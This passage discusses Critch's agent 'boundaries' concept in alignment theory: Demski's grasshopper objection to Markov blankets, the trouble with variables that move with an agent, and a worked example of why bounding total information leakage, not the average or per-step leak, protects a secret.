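Abram Demski objected in 2023 that a Markov blanket can't follow a moving agent. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates this with a grasshopper that hops in one of two directions, depending on what it senses. If each variable describes a small region of space and time, no fixed set of variables surrounds the grasshopper in both cases.

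One answer is to use variables that move with the grasshopper, such as the temperature of its skin. Demski later accepted that his argument assumes a blanket that fits neatly into a causal model. But Critch needs causal directions to tell actions from perceptions, and variables that move with the grasshopper may not have them. Choosing such variables also seems to require some idea of what the grasshopper is, which the definition was supposed to supply.

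Exact definitions remain the best protection against a better predictor where a designer can list everything that crosses the boundary, as SELENE does for network messages. Nobody can make such a list for a person or an animal, because heat, sound and movement constantly cross the boundary. Critch therefore requires only that infiltration and exfiltration be small.

How small a leak looks depends on how one combines the amounts leaked at each step. If a system reveals a 128-bit key in one step out of a million and nothing in the rest, its average leak is only 0.000128 bits per step. If it reveals a thousandth of a bit at every step, the maximum per step is tiny, but 128,000 steps could reveal the whole key. To protect a secret from an observer who can combine many small clues, the designer has to limit the total leaked for as long as the secret matters.
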